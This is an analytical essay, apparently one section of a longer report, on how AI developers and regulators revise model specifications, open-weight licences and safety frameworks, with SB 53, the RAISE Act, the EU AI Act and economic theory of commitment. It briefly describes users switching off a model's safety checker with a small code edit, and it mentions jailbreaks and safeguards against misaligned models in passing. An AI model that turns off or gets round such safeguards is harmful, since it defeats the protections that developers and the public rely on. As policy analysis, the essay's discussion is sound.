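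Training can fail to teach a rule even when the rule has not changed, so the revision does not explain the whole gap between the new Model Spec and how models behave. OpenAI had made a similar admission about the February 2025 version, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals. When a model departs from the new Model Spec, an outsider usually cannot tell whether OpenAI trained it under the old wording or tried to teach it the new wording and failed.

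Publishing the specification before training a model to follow it gives OpenAI's staff a clear goal and lets outsiders criticise a rule before the company has spent months on that training. But readers may mistake a plan for a description of the product they are using. OpenAI could reduce the confusion by stating which version it used to train each model and listing the main rules that the model does not yet follow.

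The Model Spec also covers how a model should treat a user who changes their own rules. Suppose someone tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. As thezvi describes OpenAI's rule, the model should check before ordering, but go ahead if the user expressly sets the earlier instruction aside. This keeps the user in control at the time of the request. thezvi would prefer to let people make such a restriction harder to undo, which would give more weight to what they wanted when thinking ahead.

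### Moving sensitive conversations to another model

OpenAI had already found a way to apply newer safety training without changing an older model. On 2 September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. It would do this whichever model the user had chosen.

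The announcement came a week after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In September, it said its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate, partly because of deliberative alignment.

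Late that month, paying subscribers noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages to GPT-4o, an older model that many of them valued for its warmth. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing the system, which chose a model for each message separately, and that the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

Users objected that they had paid for a choice of model and that OpenAI was overriding that choice without telling them at the time. Some complained that the system reacted to harmless emotional conversations and treated adults like children. They were more distrustful because this came soon after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August, when it introduced GPT-5. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, after many of them protested.

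These complaints should be weighed against a safety benefit. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that clinicians had compared responses from an updated GPT-5 with those from GPT-4o in difficult mental-health conversations, and had found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the newer model, depending on the subject. OpenAI ran the study itself and tested a version released after the complaints began, but a reduction of that size would justify some loss of choice for people in danger.

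The safety benefit does not justify leaving users to discover the switch for themselves. A short notice beside the answer would have preserved most of that benefit, although OpenAI might reasonably worry that it would make a distressed person feel rejected. Users could also have judged the system better if OpenAI had published how often it switched conversations that needed no special care.

OpenAI promised in its terms to give at least 30 days' notice of changes to those terms that would materially harm users. This was little help to subscribers here, because the company had changed the service, not the terms.

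### Open-weight licences

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot route conversations in this way, because other people run the copies. Some early open-weight licences still reserved a right to intervene. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence of August 2022 covered the first versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It prohibited uses such as exploiting minors and required anyone who passed on the model to pass on the same restrictions.

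The licence's "Updates and Runtime Restrictions" clause gave the licensor the right to restrict use that violated the licence, "remotely or otherwise", to update the model electronically and to modify its output. Users had to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The earlier BigScience RAIL licence, written for the language model BLOOM, contains much the same clause.

This gives the developer considerable legal power over copies in use, but a file of weights has no built-in connection to the developer, and a person can run it on an offline computer. The developer may therefore have the right to block a prohibited use but no way to detect it, let alone stop it.

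A developer could maintain a connection to downloaded weights by distributing them in encrypted form and requiring the user's software to obtain a key from the developer's server. The developer could then refuse the key to someone who broke the licence. But users would depend on the developer to keep the server running, which removes much of the reason for downloading the weights. Anyone who extracted the decrypted weights could also run them without requesting another key.

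Users can also disable a filter supplied with the weights. Stable Diffusion's developers distributed it with a safety checker that replaced suspected explicit images with a blank picture. Users had the code, so they could switch the checker off with a small edit.

The duty to use the latest version depends on users' cooperation. Stability AI removed many explicit images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Many users thought the new version was worse, partly because of how it handled people and artistic styles, and kept using version 1.5. The version 1.5 licence did not specify whether "reasonable efforts" required users to accept a model that did their work less well. For version 2.0, Stability AI adopted a revised licence that dropped the duty to update but kept the right to restrict prohibited use.

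Meta's licence for Llama 4, dated April 2025, has no clause allowing Meta to change the agreement on its own. Meta can terminate the licence if the user breaches a term, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. A user who brings certain intellectual property claims against Meta concerning Llama also loses permission to use it. The licence gives Meta no general right to withdraw permission from a user who complies with its terms.

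The acceptable use policy, which users must follow, is less fixed than the rest of the agreement. Meta keeps it on a web page and refers users there for the most recent copy. Meta could argue that anyone who downloaded the model must follow later edits. A downloader could reply that they accepted only the policy as it stood at the time, because nothing in the licence expressly lets Meta add restrictions afterwards. The answer might depend on how clearly the web page had warned users about changes.

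### Why old copies keep their old terms

A developer can attach different conditions to a new version because nobody yet has permission to use it. Someone who has already downloaded the old version can keep using it under the old licence.

Meta has both loosened and tightened its licence terms with new Llama releases. Its licence for Llama 3 barred people from using the model's output to improve other large language models. Meta dropped that ban for Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but the change did not automatically free people still using Llama 3. Two months later, Meta withheld the rights to Llama 3.2's new image-reading models from individuals and companies based in the European Union. A company there could not get the new models under that licence, but it could keep using its copy of Llama 3.1.

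A developer can always choose not to enforce a restriction. In November 2024 Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, although Llama's acceptable use policy banned military applications. Meta didn't need other users to agree because it was giving up its own right. Adding a restriction to downloaded copies is harder because it takes away a permission that users already have.

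The stability of downloaded weights protects people who build on them. A company that had downloaded its model would not lose it in a shutdown like Claude Fable 5's. But this stability is dangerous if researchers later discover that a model can do something harmful. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who want to misuse the model have no reason to install it.

A developer can still sue a company that breaks the licence or ask hosting sites to take copies down. A large business will usually obey rather than risk a lawsuit, but legal action is much less useful against an anonymous user. Copyright also may not protect model weights, because a training process produces the numbers automatically. If it doesn't, a developer may have to rely on contract law, which generally binds only people who accepted the licence and may not cover someone who got the file from a stranger.

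Even removing a model from the internet may achieve little. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its models from Hugging Face, including the standard copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Programs that fetched the model from that address stopped working until their owners changed the link. Other users had kept the weights and soon uploaded copies to the same site, as the licence allowed.

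## Laws on changing safety frameworks and on systems already released

A developer can usually rewrite its own safety framework, but some laws now regulate how it does so. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from 1 January 2027. Neither law forbids a company from weakening its framework. The European Union's Code of Practice has its own rules on updates. The EU has also had to decide how far its AI Act should cover systems already on the market. In July 2026, it postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, six days before many of them were due to apply.

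### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, follow and publish a framework on ten subjects. These include how the developer sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights and when it updates the framework.

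The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification". A developer that sees a change as a clarification may therefore decide that it does not have to publish a justification. If Anthropic made its May 2025 change to insider security today, the company and its critics might disagree about whether the duty applied.

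Because of the 30-day period, a company could loosen a rule, release a model under the new version and publish its reasons afterwards. Anthropic's own procedure is stricter and requires the company to publish an amendment by the day it takes effect. SB 53 does require a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework, and this summary may reveal that it has departed from the published text. The Attorney General could also argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes a new one, though the law does not expressly settle this.

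A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish a required document or report a serious incident, or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. It is a far smaller share for the leading developers.

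Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so a customer or campaign group that spots a breach can only report it. The law also protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. This protection may matter more than the size of the fine, because most evidence of whether a company follows its framework is inside the company.

### Following a framework and weakening it

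SB 53 requires a company to follow its safety framework while it is in force, but does not stop the company from replacing it with a weaker one. Suppose a framework states that the company will not release a model until outside testers have approved the model's safeguards. Releasing a model without that approval would break the law, but the company could lawfully release the same model if it first deleted the requirement and published the new framework with a justification within 30 days of the change. The law sets no standard for how good the justification has to be.

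The duty still has some value. Nothing in SB 53 excuses a violation of an earlier version of the framework, so a company cannot safely break a rule and amend it afterwards. The company must also put its reasons for the change on record, so employees, journalists and later investigators can compare them with what it knew at the time.

To address opponents' concerns, lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

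There are reasonable arguments for allowing companies to loosen their frameworks. If a company could never withdraw a promise, it would promise less, and it might have to keep running a test that researchers had found useless. A ban would also require someone to decide which changes count as weakening. That is hard when one amendment weakens a framework in some ways and strengthens it in others, as Anthropic's revised threshold for novel weapons did in May 2026. The drawback is that SB 53 gives the public little protection when a company has the strongest commercial reason to change its rules.

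### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over the duty to follow a framework began about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required at that level.

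OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that this model lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project doubted the conclusion because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

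OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intention in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

A case like this could depend on whether the safety report clarified the framework or modified it. If the report explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had complied. If it modified the framework, OpenAI may have breached the old version by releasing the model, and may also have been required to publish the revised framework with a justification. SB 53 excuses incorrect statements that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but this exception covers only statements. If OpenAI honestly misread its framework,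 the exception might therefore protect what it said about its compliance without excusing the release.

Nolan described a public allegation, not a court filing. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there is no public record of a penalty over the model.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach

On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. He had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

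In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its monitoring and its isolated test environments. These allegations resemble a breach of SB 53, but the complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead. The claims may still overlap with SB 53, because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones.

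The older laws suit this case better than SB 53 in some ways. SB 53's framework duties concern catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The breach caused no harm on that scale. SB 53's penalty section also provides only for fines, whereas Bonta wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he also seeks any profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

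An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Other developers may face similar scrutiny. The California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that the state was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

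### Why Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. It explains in the policy that it wants to focus on its most important measures instead of covering every legal obligation. The two documents also use different definitions of "catastrophic risk". In the voluntary policy, the term refers to the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The statutory definition includes much smaller disasters.

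Keeping its voluntary policy separate from its SB 53 framework also reduces Anthropic's legal exposure, whether or not that was the reason for doing so. If the two were the same document, each broken promise could lead to a penalty, and the company's lawyers would have good reason to remove any commitment it might fail to meet. A separate policy lets Anthropic set goals beyond what the law requires.

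The drawback is that people may read one document while the state enforces another. For example, if Anthropic broke its remaining promises to delay a model, California could penalise it for failing to follow its framework only if those promises were part of the framework the law covers. Anthropic can include them by repeating them in the compliance document, or leave them out.

The separation may not be complete, however. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the Attorney General could argue that much of the Responsible Scaling Policy qualifies, whatever Anthropic calls it. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements, in any document, about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy, California might be able to act on that claim even if it could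 not penalise Anthropic for breaking the policy.

The same uncertainty affects OpenAI. In February, the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that SB 53 made binding. Three months later, OpenAI published its companion document on the new laws. Companies could help readers by marking which promises in each policy they accept as legally binding.

### New York and the European Code of Practice

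The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger than California's SB 53. It would have prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a company could not have made a dangerous release lawful by editing its framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the rest close to SB 53.

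The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are large-scale harms to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. A company can sign the voluntary Code of Practice to help show that it complies. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
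|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review of the framework | Every year | Every year | Every 12 months, or sooner if the framework or the company's adherence to it may no longer be adequate |
| After a change | Publish a material modification and a justification within 30 days | Much the same as California | Record what changed and why, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days |
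| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | From two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None for breaking the Code itself, but up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act |

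California and the EU also differ in who is told about a change. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts California's required public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. Under the Code, a company publishes summaries of its framework only where necessary. The AI Office can see the details that a company would redact for the public and can question the company about them, but outsiders may learn less about a change in Europe than in California.

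The Code comes closer to a ban on weakening safety frameworks. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for developers from the evaluator METR, quotes the Code's requirement for a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as going "beyond best practice". A company that dropped a widely used safeguard without replacing it would have trouble meeting this standard, however openly it explained the decision. But if competitors dropped the same safeguard, the company could argue that best practice had changed.

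The Code also requires companies to keep examining models after release. As METR interprets it, a company must repeat its full risk assessment at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with some exceptions. One exception is for models whose abilities, tendencies and uses have not changed since the last report. A company could therefore have to reconsider a release even if neither its framework nor the law has changed.

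### Models and systems that were already on the market

A new law can apply to existing products at once, give their makers time to adapt, or exempt them. SB 53 has no general exemption for older models, so a developer's framework must cover its frontier models, including those released before 2026. But the developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so it has considerable influence over when it must report.

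The EU used all three approaches. Article 111 of the AI Act contains most of the transitional rules, which were as follows when the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

| Product | On the market before | What the law required |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Compliance by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems in general | 2 August 2026 | Nothing under the high-risk rules, unless the design changed significantly from that date |
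| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2026 | Compliance by 2 August 2030, even without a design change |
| Parts of certain large EU databases, such as those for borders and visas | 2 August 2027 | Compliance by the end of 2030 |

None of these rules protects a practice that the Act bans, such as scraping facial images from the internet to build a recognition database. The bans have applied to both old and new systems since February 2025.

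A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and other companies often build products on it. Older general-purpose models got two extra years to comply but no permanent exemption. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission accepted that a provider might be unable to recover information about past training or retrain the model. The provider must then disclose and justify the gap.

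In a passage that METR quotes, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model, whether before or after release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.1 on 5 August, three days after the cut-off. If both came from the same run, the guidelines suggest that Anthropic also had until August 2027 to comply for Opus 4.1, whereas the duties would have applied immediately to a newly pre-trained model.

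A high-risk system is a finished product or service for a sensitive purpose, such as hiring, lending or controlling a medical device. A design change matters much more for these systems, because it can end an otherwise indefinite exemption. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, equate a "significant change" with the Act's term "substantial modification". A substantial modification is either a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act, or a change in the system's purpose. This definition is awkward for older systems, because their providers never had to carry out that assessment.

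### One hiring system, two release dates

Software for ranking job applicants counts as high-risk because it affects access to employment. Under the original dates, a company that first put such software on the EU market on 1 August 2026 would not have had to meet the high-risk requirements. Private employers using the software would not have had the Act's duties for users of high-risk systems, such as assigning trained people to oversee it.

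If the company had released identical software a day later, it would first have had to set up a risk-management process, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation and design the software so that people could oversee it. It would then have had to assess its own compliance and register the system in an EU database. An applicant's legal protection could have differed greatly depending on which version the employer had bought, even though both ranked people in the same way.

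Later changes to the older software could end its exemption. Correcting a spelling mistake or patching a security flaw would probably not affect it. Extending the software to recommend which employees to dismiss would change its purpose and bring it under the Act. Replacing the language model that ranks the applicants is harder to classify, but it would probably end the exemption if it changed the accuracy of the rankings or how different groups were ranked.

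The exemption therefore gives the company a reason not to improve an old product. A better model might reduce discrimination but also trigger all the duties the company had avoided. But if every old system had to comply at once, some employers would lose software they relied on because its maker had closed down or could not justify the cost of complying. A fixed final deadline, like the one for public authorities, would give companies time to adapt without exempting old products indefinitely.

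### How the Omnibus moved the high-risk dates

In November 2025, less than nine months before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported that month.

| High-risk systems | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the Omnibus | Delay |
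|---|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The best argument for the delay is that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed. The Act sets general requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves much of the detail to European standards bodies. A company that follows an official standard can presume it meets the matching requirement. But those bodies had missed their original 2025 deadline, and several member states had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without the delay, companies would have had to spend money on compliance systems they might soon have to rebuild.

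Digital rights groups such as EDRi opposed the Omnibus. The people assessed by high-risk systems did not cause the delay to the standards, yet they must wait longer for protection in decisions about jobs and loans. Postponing the rules also favoured companies that had done little to prepare over those that had spent money to meet the original date. Because the new law arrived so late, careful companies had to keep working towards August 2026 until the last week. Now that the EU has moved the dates once, some may expect it to do so again.

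The standards argument supports a delay for duties that depend on missing standards, but it is weaker for other duties. An employer does not need a technical standard to tell applicants that it is using AI to help assess them. The EU could have started such duties on time and postponed only the technical ones, although companies would then have had to follow two timetables for the same system.

The delay may also have a permanent effect through Article 111. The Commission proposed moving the cut-off for older systems along with the start of the high-risk rules. Systems released before 2 December 2027 would then be exempt, including the hiring software released on 2 August 2026. The Commission explained in a recital that once a company had lawfully sold one unit, it could keep selling others of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stayed the same.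 A company could therefore release a system during the 16-month delay and still be selling it to private employers in 2030. The EU could have given companies more time without this effect by postponing the duties and leaving the cut-off at August 2026.

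## When a later change is justified, and why timing matters

When the EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026, companies that had spent money to meet the original date lost out to those that had waited. In most of the other cases too, people acted on a rule before it was triggered, and the rule-maker then found a reason to change it. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have long studied this problem in other settings. Much of the apparent conflict between their arguments disappears if we separate a rule-maker who has learned something new from one who has only reached the point where the rule is burdensome to keep.

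### Why a good plan stops being attractive

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that always chooses the best policy for its current situation can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule. The cause is what economists call time inconsistency, where the plan that was best at the start is no longer best, even by the planner's own standards, when the time comes to carry it out.

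Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, and the government announces that it will never build dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they know the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build there anyway. The government, acting sensibly at every step, ends up with the houses it wanted to prevent and pays for levees to protect them.

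In the two-period version of the model, the government sets a policy π₁ now and π₂ later, people make decisions x₁ now and x₂ later, and S measures how well society does. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people's decisions depend on policy. A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as given and chooses π₂ so that:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0

A government that could commit itself at the start would add another term to the left-hand side:

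(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

This term represents reliance. It multiplies how much people's early decisions depend on the policy they expect later by how much those decisions matter to society. The two governments choose the same policy only if the term is zero.

The problem can arise even when a government is neither selfish nor short-sighted. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that Kydland and Prescott found it even in a society of identical households. Later policymakers have no reason to count the effect of their choice on what people did earlier, because those people have already acted.

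The original paper also discusses patents. Once somebody has invented a product, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, but few people recommend this because it would discourage the next inventor. The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic was similar, because wider terms would have helped the department immediately but could have discouraged the next supplier.

The EU's delay is more like the flood plain example. If companies expect a deadline to move, fewer of them prepare, and their lack of preparation becomes a reason to move it. The late technical standards are enough to explain the 2026 delay on their own, but companies that expect another delay might still not prepare for the new dates.

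Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. If a government keeps trying to produce this surprise, people learn to expect it, and the country ends up with higher inflation without lower unemployment. Similarly, a developer that loosened its commitments whenever they became burdensome could lose the benefits of making them, because outsiders would stop believing them.

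### A promise to pause, in numbers

Suppose an AI developer promises to pause if its model crosses a threshold. Because people trust the promise, the developer gains customers, staff and goodwill from regulators, which together are worth 8 units. The model has a 50 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, and pausing would lose the developer 10 units.

| Arrangement | Trust earned | Expected cost | Expected value |
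|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A promise that the developer will keep | 8 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 3 |
| A promise that everyone expects it to break | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A promise that an outside body can waive when a pause would be pointless | 8 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 4 |

At the start, the developer should want to make the promise and be held to it, since a gain of 3 is better than none. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer already has the trust, so keeping its word brings only a loss of 10. It gains by breaking the promise unless the penalty is at least 10. If outsiders would detect only half of all breaches, the penalty for each detected breach would have to be at least 20.

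The last row gives the expected value if the pause proves pointless in one triggered case in five, perhaps because a second test shows that the first was wrong, and an outside body can waive it in those cases. The probability of a pause then falls from 50 to 40 per cent, which raises the expected value from 3 to 4.

These results depend on several assumptions. The developer receives all the trust before it learns whether the model will cross the threshold, and it cares only about the average result. The penalty includes fines and anything else it would lose by breaking its word, such as future customers. The outside body recognises every pointless pause, never waives a useful one, and costs nothing to run. People trust the promise just as much when they know it can be waived. The last assumption is doubtful, and if doubts about the outside body reduced the trust from 8 to 7, the developer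 would lose the whole benefit of the waiver. If the developer granted its own waivers, it could save 10 by granting one every time, so people would have little reason to trust the promise.

Suppose early tests raise the chance of crossing the threshold to 90 per cent. A new promise on the same terms would be worth 8 − 9 = −1, so a developer that hadn't already made it would not make it now. A developer that had made it has even more to gain by withdrawing it, because it avoids an expected loss of 9 and keeps the trust it has already earned. A heavy penalty for breaking the promise achieves little if the developer can withdraw it without penalty the week before. SB 53 has this weakness, since California can fine a company for breaking its framework but not for replacing it with a weaker one.

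The example leaves out the people the pause is supposed to protect, so it shows whether the developer has a reason to make the promise but not whether the pause would be good for the public. It also leaves out competitors, who are central to Anthropic's collective-action argument. If the developer would lose 30 instead of 10 by pausing while rivals carried on, the promise would be worth −7 from the beginning, and no penalty for breaking it would persuade a developer to make it.

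### Rules written before anyone knows whom they will burden

Early rules may also be fairer. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that someone who cannot predict whether she will be on the winning or losing side of her group's later decisions has a selfish reason to choose rules that suit the average member. They compared this to players agreeing on the rules of a game before it starts, when nobody knows which rule will help them in a particular round. To rig the rules, a player would have to predict which situations will arise and how they will turn out under each rule, and would still need everyone else to agree.

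A developer writing its own safety framework is never quite in this position, because it already knows that it would bear the losses from a pause and that the public would get most of the protection. But it does not yet know which model will reach a threshold, how much it would lose from a delay, or which safeguards will be ready. Even this limited ignorance makes it harder to fit a standard to a particular product. OpenAI no longer had that advantage when it judged Astra's safeguards, because it knew what the model could do and roughly what it would lose by waiting.

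The argument works better for a common rule that several developers adopt before any of them knows who will reach a threshold first. Buchanan and Tullock warned, however, that their reasoning has little relevance when a group knows it is dominant, because such a group has no economic reason to accept equal terms. An AI company with a clear lead might oppose a limit because it would bind that company first, and its rivals might support the limit for the same reason. By November 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both proposing common rules, each probably had a good idea of how it would fare under them.

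The export-control directive on Claude Fable 5 was further from this ideal than any of the companies' own rules. The government wrote a condition for one named company after deciding it wanted that company's models offline.

### What people can only learn later

The main argument for revising a rule later is that the people who wrote it did not know enough. David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is new, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, explains that new technologies are still changing, and that their effects typically become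 clear only after people have deployed them widely and come to depend on them.

Collingridge's dilemma arises from ignorance, while Kydland and Prescott's result holds even if the government knows exactly what its policies will do. A developer that discovers a new danger has a new reason to revise its rules. If it has discovered only that a pause would delay a profitable product, it is in the situation the promise was meant for. In practice, a developer tends to make both discoveries together, because the tests that show what its model can do also show that keeping the promise would soon cost it money. This makes late changes hard for outsiders to judge.

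The dilemma is most severe for open weights, because the developer loses most of its control once people download the model. Early rules therefore matter most for these models, even though the developer knows no more about the risks than it would with a hosted model.

Genus and Stirling stress that Collingridge also proposed remedies. He wanted decisions about technology to be easy to correct and systems to tolerate mistakes. He recommended keeping several technical options open so that society does not depend on any one. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, many customers could return to older Claude models, which limited the damage.

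A developer can follow this advice and make its technology easy to correct without making its promises about that technology easy to revise. It could keep a firm promise to pause and limit the damage from a pause, for example by releasing models in stages and maintaining older ones. If this reduced the damage in the invented example from 10 to 6, the promise would be worth 5 instead of 3, and a penalty of 6 would be enough to enforce it.

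Collingridge's remedies also allow decision-makers to use what they know about a type of decision when they lack details about the particular technology. For example, Anthropic could not foresee the specific Fable 5 bypass, but it did expect jailbreaks of some kind. A developer can plan for jailbreaks, so it has a weak case if it later describes the discovery of an ordinary one as an unforeseeable change.

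### When a developer may be released from a promise

The usual way out of a promise is to ask the person who received it for a release. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed in *Methods of Ethics* that thoughtful people accept that the recipient can cancel the obligation. *Promises* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a principle from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon that includes the same condition. Roughly, if someone deliberately assures another person that he will do something, knowing that she wants the assurance, he must do it unless she consents to his not doing it or he has a special justification.

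The parties to a contract can consent to a change, as OpenAI and the Department of War could by negotiating new wording for their agreement, but the public has no practical way to consent to a change in a safety framework. Sidgwick considered a similar difficulty with promises to people who have died or cannot be reached. If circumstances have changed, most people would try to do what the recipient would have wanted, but he thought this made the obligation very vague. A developer that drops a pause on the grounds that the world would be safer without it reasons similarly, because it decides what the public would want without asking.

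Only the people a pause protects, or someone acting for them, should be able to release a developer from a promise to pause. The philosopher Pruss (2015) gives the example of a manager who promises to fire an employee if the employee is late for another important meeting. The promise would be pointless if the employee could cancel it. Customers eager for a new model might be just as happy to release the developer from its promise, so their consent should not be enough.

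The developer is a poor choice for that role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Albrecht's argument that a person who makes a promise can sometimes accept it for the recipient, as a parent might for a young child, but only if he is already responsible for the recipient. A company is not responsible for the public in that way. Thomas Hobbes gave a more basic reason in the seventeenth century, writing that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound", because anyone who can bind himself can also release himself. A company that can cancel its own policy is in nearly the same position, although it may still have to answer to its board, its staff and the law.

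Changed circumstances may be a better excuse. Sidgwick thought almost everyone would agree that the recipient ought to release the promisor if events had made the effects of keeping the promise very different from what both expected. People disagree about what follows if the recipient refuses. Some would say that every promise carries an unspoken condition that it holds only while important circumstances stay the same, but Sidgwick objected that this would make the duty much less definite. Elsewhere he distinguished a change in circumstances from a change in what we know about the consequences, and found that conscientious people disagree about both.

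Hobbes was stricter about agreements in which one side fears that the other will not perform. He allowed this fear as an excuse only if it arose from something new, because a fear that did not stop someone from making the agreement could not excuse him from keeping it.

This test suits the AI cases because it depends on when the reason for a change became available. OpenAI's August 2026 safeguards pass easily because the Hugging Face breach was new. Anthropic's decision to replace its pause commitment passes only partly. The company had expected from the start that it might be unable to build the later safeguards alone, but it learned only afterwards that governments would not be ready to help. Anthropic's May 2025 change to insider security does worst, because its argument that insider theft added little to the risk appears to have been just as available in October 2024, when it adopted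 the stricter wording.

A developer can reply that a policy it openly reserves the right to revise was never a full promise. Sidgwick also partly answered this objection. If someone unintentionally creates an expectation, we can ask what an ordinary person would have expected in the circumstances. Anyone who departs from the usual understanding without saying so should bear the loss if others are misled. By that standard, the opening summary of version 2.2 counts against Anthropic despite its warnings.

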